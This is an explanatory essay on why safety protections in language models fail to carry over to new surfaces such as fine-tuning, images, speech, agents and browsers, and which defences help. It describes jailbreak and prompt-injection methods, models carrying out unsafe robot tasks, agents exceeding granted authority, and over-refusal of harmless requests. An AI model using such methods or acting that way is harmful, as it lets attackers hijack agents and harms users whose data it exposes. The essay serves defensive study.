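Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. It did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the card's summary that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so a model can evidently do well on these tests and still get worse in a related area.

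Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists text that users paste into their messages among the things that need to be handled differently than with Opus 5. This may be the same weakness, although Anthropic does not make the connection there. Pasted text would be hard for any model to handle, because a stranger's email pasted into a chat arrives as part of the user's own message. Probes that inspect only pages and tool results would miss it.

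Cheaper models have improved as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Companies are likely to use such a model to read large numbers of documents and web pages, so its resistance to hidden commands may matter as much in practice as that of the most capable models.

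Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, again as one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's extra safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology. They are aimed at users who misuse the model, so its resistance to prompt injection has to come from its training and from the safeguards in each agent product. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that Fable's system card covers prompt injection in a separate section.

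### Whether the problem is solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted Opus 5's zero in the browser with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It also noted that the zero depends on auto mode.

The two are compatible. OpenAI's statement is about whether anyone can rule out every attack, as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubted that month. Anthropic's result is about how often one set of attacks worked. Even as a measurement, a zero leaves room for failures. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true share of scenarios that an attacker could break might still be as high as

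1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

at the usual 95% level of confidence. They were not a random sample, and a new kind of attack could do much better than that.

Low attack success rates also matter more on the web than in a private inbox, because one page with a planted instruction can reach every agent that visits it. If 100,000 agents read the page and the instruction worked on one in a thousand, the attacker would hijack 100 of them. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

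The tests exaggerate the danger in some ways. The attacker practises on the same scenarios that count towards the score, and the agent always comes across the planted text. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use. This is plausible, but it has not published a measured rate for real use.

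Some attacks exploit the software around the model instead of fooling the model. Constantin reported that the security company Manifold Security showed in July 2026 that any other extension in the user's browser could trigger Claude for Chrome and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude's extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking first.

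The model received what looked like a normal command from its own software and carried it out. Training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no planted instruction to detect. The attacker must first get the user to install a malicious extension, which is a real obstacle. An extension with broad permissions could probably read the same pages without Claude, so the flaw matters most when an extension has few permissions and can use Claude's instead. This is another confused deputy problem, but the flaw is in ordinary code, and developers can fix it by checking where a command came from.

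An attack on auto mode reportedly worked outside the browser too. It succeeded 80% of the time in Claude Code in August 2026, according to SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a machine-written summary of a post by Willison.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

Anthropic's figures get so much attention partly because its competitors publish few of their own. VentureBeat compared what the four companies had disclosed by spring 2026 and found that no two had measured the same thing.

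| Developer | What it tested | Attacks used | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, desktop and browser | Adaptive attackers, a fixed benchmark and a one-week public bounty | Success rates by surface, with and without safeguards |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Connectors, which link the model to other services | Known attacks | A robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google (Gemini 3) | No surface reported | None reported | A statement that resistance had increased, without figures |
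| Meta (Llama) | Separate protective software, on 97 benchmark tasks | A public benchmark | Success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% |

OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model, GPT-5.4-thinking, to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not present this as a decline, whereas Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 and gave the numbers.

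Meta's result measures its protective software. It does not show how a particular Llama model behaves in a product, which depends on whether the developer who downloaded the model also installed the software. Google's model card lists prompt injection under mitigations. Google also runs red-teaming under a separate safety framework, but VentureBeat found that the framework did not cover prompt injection.

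Developers also differ in how much they disclose about tests other than prompt injection. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief document on Gemini 3 Pro, which mentioned many tests without giving their results. He complained that Anthropic also withheld some results, though fewer. His later *GPT 5.5* described OpenAI's card for that model as stingy.

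These habits make more open developers look worse. The one test that covers several developers' models suggests that Claude is not the riskiest choice, but a buyer who saw only the headline figures (31.5% for Anthropic, 0.963 for OpenAI and nothing for Google) might conclude that it was. Gray Swan built the test with Anthropic and other developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. It uses 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they had worked on several models.

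In the results Anthropic published in July, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for a competitor's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, close to GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were at 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Sol's figures also show the unevenness described above, since 15 independent attempts at 3.1% each would have succeeded at least once about 38% of the time, rather than 20.0%.

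Anthropic chose to publish this comparison and had an interest in the outcome. But the Claude models ran without their additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offered them to the public, with whatever safeguards that included. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because the people who devised the attacks had practised on it.

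## Why protection did not carry over

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions, and Opus 5 was much harder to hijack in a browser than Opus 4.8. This suggests that earlier models had seen too few such pages. Safety training that covered too narrow a range of inputs could explain most of the seven cases, but there are three other possible explanations. The new way of using the model may have given users control that the provider once held. Data and instructions may reach the model through the same channel. Or the filters around the model may work on only one format.

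### Mismatched generalisation

The idea that safety training is too narrow comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the problem mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training uses a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training, so the model picks up many abilities that the safety training doesn't cover.

Suppose a developer wants a model never to reveal how a novel ends, and trains it to decline thousands of typed English questions about endings. The model had already learned to read Welsh, so it can also interpret a question about the ending in Welsh. Whether it declines that question depends on how far the training generalizes beyond the English examples, which the developer can find out only by testing.

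Let U be the set of inputs that a model can understand and act on, and R the set to which its refusals extend. The exposed inputs are those in U but not in R:

U \ R.

A larger model trained on more text understands a wider range of requests, but the range it learns to refuse grows only if its safety training expands too. Making models more capable can therefore make them more vulnerable. For example, Wei and colleagues tried requests in an unusual format that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered some of the harmful ones.

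"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. For every request, at least one of 28 jailbreaks worked on each model. Claude resisted all the role-play jailbreaks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it seems to have learned to refuse the format more than the harmful content.

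Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe. This may fit some of the agents better, since developers also train models to call tools that suit a request.

Both ideas are still hypotheses. Outsiders can't see what a company's safety training contained, so Wei's team could confirm theirs only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". Mismatched generalisation is also too easy to apply after the fact, because whenever a jailbreak works, somebody can say that the training didn't cover it.

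### Where the explanation holds up

Translated requests closely resemble the spoiler example. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three small open models on 572 harmful requests, each translated into 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation.

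Robots are a stricter test of the hypothesis, because it was not built to explain them. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave five unsafe tasks to seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models then controlled a real robot. GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse in any of its trials with the real robot, although it had refused every text request.

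Part of that drop has little to do with refusal. Four of the five tasks sound mundane, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and the model has to identify the danger itself. In 174 real runs where models went ahead with that task, the models' output never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite those hazards in text. Some models misidentified a doll as a bag. Even the one directly harmful instruction was only to stab that doll. Each task had only one wording.

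Missing information can't fully explain the models' failure to refuse, however. When the researchers listed the objects and asked in text for a robot's plan, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. When given the same list and control of the simulated arm, they never refused it. The models' knowledge of the danger seems to have depended on the setting in which they had learned to talk about it.

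Gupta and colleagues found signs of something similar inside the tool-using models they tested. In each model, they identified the direction of internal activity that best separates harmful from harmless requests, once in chat and once with tools. They then compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. Qwen, Mistral and Gemma scored 0.74 to 0.80, which means much of the distinction carried over from chat to tool use. Command R scored 0.39 and Llama 0.21. Model size did not predict how often a model made an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused in chat, which suggests that scale alone won't fix the problem.

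### Where protection did spread

Most current models refuse plain spoken requests in English about as often as typed ones, which seems to conflict with the hypothesis. Developers may have added speech to their safety training, which would make this result consistent with the hypothesis, but they haven't published enough to tell.

Protection learned in text has also spread to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing selected content. Unlearning with text alone cut attack success to below 8% for text and for images paired with text. Adding images to the training did not help further and took up to six times as much computation. The researchers had expected some transfer because these models convert every input into the form their language model uses.

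In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the same effect, but with an exception. After unlearning in text, attacks with matching harmful images succeeded only 0.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. But when the forbidden request appeared in the picture as written words, as much as 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour came back across three older models. The protection carried over much better to pictures of dangerous things than to pictures of sentences about them, so "images" is too broad a category for describing what safety training covers.

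How a developer trains refusals may matter as much as how many formats the training examples cover. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the o1 model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. The company reported "strong generalization" to unfamiliar situations in its own tests. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* found that ordinary refusal-trained models resisted unfamiliar attacks much better when the researchers sampled more answers and selected the best. The models already had the knowledge they needed, but their training did not bring it out reliably. Like Hahm's fine-tuned agents, they can probably recognise harm in more situations than they have learned to refuse.

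### Control, channels and filters

Customers' control over the model best explains the fine-tuning cases. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who can change both a model and its input has strictly more power than one who can change only the input. Fine-tuning customers have only part of that power, but chat users cannot alter the weights at all. Customers who trained on harmless data also weakened refusals, so the effect does not depend on malicious intent.

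The control explanation also fits attacks that use finely altered images. Failed attempts to transfer these images to other models support it, because the attacks depended on access to the target model's weights. It does not explain attacks that use pictures of ordinary writing, which give the user no finer control than typing does. Nor does it explain why agents accept harmful tasks, since the user types much the same request as in chat and only the model has gained new powers.

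Planted instructions can work because the model reads an outsider's text in the same sequence of tokens as the user's. This shared channel explains little about jailbreaks, in which the user is entitled to give instructions but asks for something the model should refuse. It also doesn't determine how often attacks succeed, since Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both read instructions and data in one sequence but differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks.

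Filters are a different kind of cause, because they act after or around the model's own decision. Leaving aside mistakes by the user and limits on tools, the chance that a harmful answer gets out is

P(model complies) × P(filters miss it, given that the model complied).

The other three causes raise the first factor, and a filter built for the wrong format raises the second. Wei's team argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they guard, since a filter can't flag a message it can't read. This happened in the image tests, where Llama Guard received only innocent questions because the harmful half of each request was in the picture. But a filter failure can't be the reason models in Gupta's tests refused in chat and complied when given tools, because neither setup had a filter.

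The table sets the causes against the cases. A dash means that the cause plays little part.

| Case | Training too narrow | User gains control | Shared channel | Filters for one format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of refusals after further training | Partly: refusals rested largely on the first few words, so a little training could undo them. | Strongly: the customer's examples change the weights. | – | Partly: a filter for harmful text passes harmless data that still does damage. |
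| Covert malicious fine-tuning | Partly: the model can learn conditions that its safety training never covered. | Strongly: the customer chooses what the model learns. | – | Strongly: pointwise detection misses patterns that only show across a whole file. |
| Images | Strongly: some developers added image input to models that had learned to refuse only from text. | Strongly for altered images: the user sets every pixel. | – | Strongly: a text filter sees only the typed part of the request. |
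| Speech and other sound | Weakly for plain English requests: most current models refuse them about as often as in text. | Partly: users can adjust a recording in tiny steps. | – | Strongly for voice and tone: a transcript leaves them out. |
| Instructions hidden in documents and emails | Partly: the requested action is often ordinary, so content-based refusals don't apply. | – | Strongly: the model reads a stranger's text and its user's as one sequence. | Partly: Bing Chat's check on typed messages evidently did not cover web pages. |
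| Harmful tasks carried out by agents | Strongly: models learned to refuse in words and to act through tools from different examples. | – | – | Partly: a filter that reads only the reply misses the tool call. |
| Browser and computer agents | Strongly: results in coding did not predict results on the desktop. | – | Strongly when an outsider wrote the page. | Partly: a text filter misses a misleading button in a screenshot. |

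Narrow training appears in every row, partly because the idea can be stretched to fit many cases. It best explains why protection failed for agents and readable pictures. Another cause better explains the failures with fine-tuning and planted instructions.

### Old harm, new harm and weaknesses that were never closed

Saying that a new surface "reopened" an attack implies that chat safeguards had closed it, and they had nearly done so for plain harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no maximally harmful answers to Qi's test requests until the researchers trained it on ten harmful examples. This training was a new route to the same harm, using the same requests as in chat. Covert fine-tuning, pictures of written requests, and many of the harmful tasks given to agents are similar cases.

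Chat safeguards had not contained jailbreaks. With 28 to choose from, Wei's team always found one that worked. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences on six models and found that, even within chat, results for single messages did not predict results for longer conversations on any of them. The new ways of using models often let people succeed without a clever jailbreak.

Some weaknesses had never been fixed in any system. Rando and colleagues say that even the simple problem of tiny changes that fool an image classifier remains largely unsolved. Speech recognisers had the same kind of flaw. When developers attached image and audio encoders to chat models, they exposed systems that could do more damage to these old attacks. Planted instructions work because language models have never had a clear separation between instructions and other text, though this mattered little until the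 models began reading text written by strangers.

In other cases the harm itself was new. A chat model with no access to anyone's email couldn't leak it. Suppose Dana, the property manager with the email assistant, asks it to send a tenant his lease, and it sends him the folder with everyone's leases. Her request is harmless and nobody has planted an instruction, so the assistant has nothing to refuse. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong tool here because it can only allow or block a whole action, not limit its scope. The paper proposes that a safe action does what the user intended, stays within the authority granted and isn't controlled by planted instructions. Refusing Dana's request would keep the other leases private but wouldn't do what she intended.

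GPT-4o's misaligned answers after training on insecure code were not a reopened attack either, because the questions were harmless and the original model had no reason to refuse them. "Reopened" describes perhaps half of what happened across the seven cases.

### What the published record leaves out

Researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that doesn't. Jain and colleagues included only peer-reviewed works in their survey of attacks on multimodal models, so it would omit failed attempts that were never published. Researchers have published some failures, including Schaeffer's attempts to transfer jailbreak images and Pelrine's to jailbreak GPT-4 through documents, but these are a small part of the literature.

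This kind of selection can create an apparent pattern where none exists. For example, if 40 teams compared a new surface with text, 20 might find it weaker and 20 stronger. If 90% of the first group published but only 30% of the second, readers would see 18 studies reporting a weakness and six reporting the opposite. The strength of this effect in this field is unclear. Azulay's matched comparisons of text and images came out almost even, although the literature's headlines suggest otherwise.

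The tests also distort the results. An attack's reported strength can depend on which automated judge the researchers chose, because judges define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore compared six of them on the same human-labelled answers. Some requests labelled "harmful" also aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten political requests from a well-known set, on which the original study had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be plainly allowed in two.

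Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier evaluations tested only the model, without the filters that usually surround it. They ran existing jailbreaks through several filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of them. One attack that succeeded 99% of the time on the bare Mistral-7B got past the filters only 4% of the time on average. A second attack, which succeeded 67% of the time on the bare model, got past one filter 91% of the time but almost never got past a different one. A real product runs only one or two filters, so it may lack the one that detects a given attack. The team also found that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

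These flaws inflate attack success rates more clearly than they inflate the gap between chat and other surfaces. If a study leaves out filters on both sides, the comparison may still be fair. It may even understate the gap, since a filter built for text would stop more text attacks than attacks on the new surface. A judge's errors distort the gap only if they differ between surfaces. They might differ, because an unfamiliar kind of input could well produce more confused, invented answers, which Chouldechova and colleagues note that some judges wrongly count as successes.

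The use of weak test models casts more doubt on the explanations than on the basic finding. Much of the evidence about causes comes from small open models, because researchers can look inside them. But Sun's robots ran on leading models of 2026, and Anthropic has reported the same kind of gap in its own models. Results on closed models are hard to check afterwards. Rando and colleagues note that companies update these models silently, so a later team whose attack fails may be unable to tell whether the first result was wrong or the company had fixed the flaw.

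## Which defences carry over, and whether the pattern is slowing

A defence carries over to a new surface if what it checks is still present. A filter on typed messages can't stop a spoken request, but a filter on answers still can if the model replies in text. A limit on which files an agent may open applies whatever form the request takes. Refusal training carries over from text to some other kinds of input but not all, and developers can only find out which by testing.

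### Judging the answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a filter that Anthropic has tested unusually hard. It starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without refusal training writes example questions and answers of both kinds, and the researchers have them translated, reworded and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. They then train two smaller models on the results. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after every token it estimates

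p(the whole answer is harmful | the tokens so far).

If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten test questions about weapons answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and required 23.7% more computation.

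The output classifier checked an answer without the question, so it could miss one that was harmful only in context. The image filters had a similar weakness, since each checked only half of the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange, then looked for ways to reduce the computing power it needed. The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

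| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

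The savings come from running the expensive check less often. If every exchange gets a first check costing c₁, and a share q goes on to a second check costing c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + q·c₂.

In the third version, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The last version starts with a probe of the main model's internal activity, which needs almost no extra compute because the main model has already produced that activity. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total fell to about 0.055, an eighth as much.

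The gain in security is less certain than the saving. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there was about a 12% chance of seeing one or none by luck alone. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Attackers who disguise their requests may also get worse answers. Two attacks that got past the oldest version of the filter cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

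An output classifier should work on pictures and speech as long as the harm ends up in words, and Azulay's small test with images gives some support for this. But the red-teaming behind these figures covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and every new topic needs its own rules and examples. The classifier also helps little when the output is ordinary. If Dana's assistant sends a tenant's bank details to a stranger, the message may look just like one she wanted it to send.

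### Ranking who may give instructions

To defend against planted instructions, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise the developer's standing instructions, then the user's messages, then text from tools. In the training examples, the model followed a lower-ranked instruction if it fitted the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise, it answered as it would have without that instruction, or refused if no useful answer was possible.

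This training also improved resistance to kinds of attack that its examples didn't cover. The only examples of instructions planted in tool output came from web browsing, yet the model also got better at resisting those planted in the output of other tools. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues left images and audio to future work and expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

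OpenAI has since made the rule more exact. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set B₀ of all possible answers and go down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that would satisfy the instructions at level i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some answer satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Read literally, this rule only settles conflicts between instructions. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of her email, and a message from a stranger asks the assistant to forward that summary to the sender. The two requests don't conflict, so an assistant following the rule would do both. Wallace's team had avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. But that model couldn't handle a tenant's routine request for a copy of his lease, even if Dana had told it to. Neither approach accounts for how much authority Dana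 meant to delegate.

The method works quite well as training, though. Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write conflicting messages and revise them after each failure, while a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranked instruction. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed roughly one test in eight. The model kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its win rate in general chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

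*IH-Benchmark* (2026) suggests that the skill has spread to other recent models. When tool text conflicted with the user, GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting followed the user in 88.8% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the measure, compared with 59.2% to 66.3% for GPT-4o. Newer models don't always do better, though. Grok 4.20 scored 57.1% on one measure of whether the developer's instructions override the user's, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4o.

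### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its present task needs, so that a tricked model can do less harm. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this principle to agents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

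*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the emails or web pages, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program, labels each piece of information and checks the labels against rules before every tool call.

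Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send a tenant the document he requested. The first model plans to find his email, extract the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A planted instruction can't add another step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. It could still get the second model to return the name of the wrong document, such as Dana's bank statement. The rules have to catch that. If each value v carries a list R(v) of the people who may see it, a simple rule is

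send v to person r only if r is in R(v),

and the tenant is not on the list for Dana's bank statement.

CaMeL needs no access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it with any model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with sandboxing, which restricts the permissions of the whole system. A sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email can still send private data in a plausible message, while CaMeL allows or blocks each message based on where its contents came from.

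The protection can make agents much worse at ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on a standard set of agent tasks. With the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Switching them on stopped every attack, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks collapsed. This loss may be avoidable, since the paper reports near-perfect security at normal usefulness for another design, RANDORI.

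Defences that track where information came from fail when a user tells an agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, because whoever wrote the file then decides what the agent does. The CaMeL paper treats this case as out of scope, and *The LLMbda Calculus* regards it as a limit on all defences of this kind.

CaMeL also needs rebuilding for each new kind of agent. A computer-using agent normally decides what to do after seeing the screen, but CaMeL's planner has to decide beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had the planner write out the possible branches in advance. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of larger closed models, and a malicious screen could still steer it into the wrong branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) built another version for teams of agents and a new benchmark to test it.

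### Releasing less

A developer can also limit the feature itself, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4o's speech with preset voices only. Anthropic has released its most capable models in stages. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and in June it released Fable 5 to the public after building stronger safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the weaker Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model, including those from legitimate researchers. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access without those restrictions. It also began keeping all traffic to these models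 for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Staged access helps against misuse by the general public, but it doesn't stop an outsider from planting an instruction for a vetted user's agent to read. Access also can't be withdrawn from people who have already downloaded a model's weights.

Withdrawing a closed model works immediately, but it can cut off more users than necessary. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June because the export controls applied to foreign nationals and it couldn't check nationality in real time. OpenAI is also withdrawing its fine-tuning service, but it has not cited safety as the reason.

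### Must safe action come from outside the model?

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, from June 2026, argues that training can't make an agent's actions safe and that software outside the model has to enforce the limits. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it. Whether an action is harmful depends on the authority it uses, auth(a), and the authority A that the user granted. The action stays within bounds only if

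auth(a) ⊆ A.

The command to delete an account looks the same whether or not the user is entitled to delete it. The paper argues that because this entitlement is missing from the text the model reads, training can teach only surface signs of danger.

The usual safety scores also don't measure how much an agent opens. They record whether it refused malicious tasks and accepted harmless ones, so an agent that opens the whole account gets the same score as one that opens a single folder, if both finish the task.

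In results the paper cites, a model trained to reject planted instructions deleted accounts in 78% of attacks that lacked the wording it had learned to distrust, although the original model had refused. Agents trained this way failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for agents without the training. With no attacker present, leading models used only the authority they needed throughout the task in under 15% of requests.

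Falling injection rates are good evidence against part of this argument. Training alone made Opus 5 much harder to hijack in a browser than Opus 4.8, and Guo's training held up against people who adapted their attacks. Both results are evidence against the claim that such training can teach only surface signs. The model also has more information than the paper assumes, because software can mark which text came from a web page, and the user's request often shows what they want done.

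But those rates measure only how well a model resists attacks from outsiders. An agent could ignore every planted instruction and still send the tenant a folder containing everyone's leases. Even in the browser, Opus 5 reached zero successful attacks only with checks that didn't depend on the model's own decisions. The case for such checks is therefore strongest for limiting the scope of an action, and for systems where even a rare failure is unacceptable.

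The paper acknowledges that outside enforcement has its own problem, which is that someone has to specify A. If Dana tells her assistant to "deal with the tenants", she hasn't said which files it may open or what it may send, so the software has no more information than the model about what she would allow. Specifying A gets harder when an agent passes part of the job to other agents, because someone must also decide how much of Dana's authority to pass on.

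### Seven surfaces, with dates

The table dates the seven cases by what researchers and companies have published. "First substantial mitigation" means the first published measure that blocked known attacks or clearly reduced their success. Deciding which measure qualifies is partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Opened | First public break | First substantial mitigation | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
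| Refusals lost through further training | August 2023 | October 2023 | By December 2023, for openly harmful files | Harmless data can still weaken refusals |
| Covert malicious fine-tuning | August 2023 | 2024 | 2025, in research | Detection still misses many cases |
| Images | 2023 | 2023 | Uncertain | Varies widely by model and attack |
| Speech and other sound | 2024 | 2024 | 2024, at launch | Plain English requests about as safe as text; jailbreaks still work |
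| Planted text in documents, emails and tool results | 2023 | 2023 | April 2024, in research | Much lower rates on some models; products still have flaws |
| Harmful tasks given to agents | 2023 | 2024 | Uncertain | Newer models can still get worse |
| Browser and computer agents | 2024 | 2024 for harmful tasks; by August 2025 for planted text | 2025 | Strong results for Claude in the browser, weaker on the desktop |

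Some of these dates are uncertain. Wallace and colleagues cite a 14 October 2023 report of instructions hidden in images given to GPT-4, but researchers had already attacked open image models earlier that year. They also cite a September 2022 report of prompt injection, from before customers could give these chat models tools. The mitigation dates are the least reliable, because companies often change their systems without announcing it.

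Seven cases can't show a trend. Five of the surfaces opened in 2023 and two in 2024, which is hardly any spread over time, and two of the five are the same fine-tuning service. Only four cases have a mitigation that developers are known to have used or that clearly improved a model: openly harmful training files, speech, planted text and browsers. Repair times for these four did not steadily fall. The first took about four months, speech had protection from the start, and planted text and browsers each took roughly a year. Even a steady fall across four cases would happen by chance one time in 24. The seven cases were also chosen because something went wrong, which leaves out any surface that opened without trouble.

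### Are repairs keeping up?

Optimists can point to SQL injection in ordinary software, which became much less common after programmers adopted a reliable fix. Language models have no equally reliable fix, but some of their defences now work across several ways of using a model. A developer that adds a new tool can start with a model that already ranks instructions by priority and a classifier that already checks its answers. OpenAI launched its speech feature with safeguards adapted from text, rather than adding them after the first attack.

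The best evidence for this view comes from two systems that AISI tested on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and seven hours for the second. A publicly known attack worked on the first, but the second needed a new one, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Delay is useful even when the defence eventually fails, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread.

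That comparison still covers only two systems, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies gives a less encouraging comparison for a single model, which his team took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. AISI also found that differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Protection improved mainly where companies worked on it, so there is no reason to expect a neglected attack surface to become safe as models get smarter.

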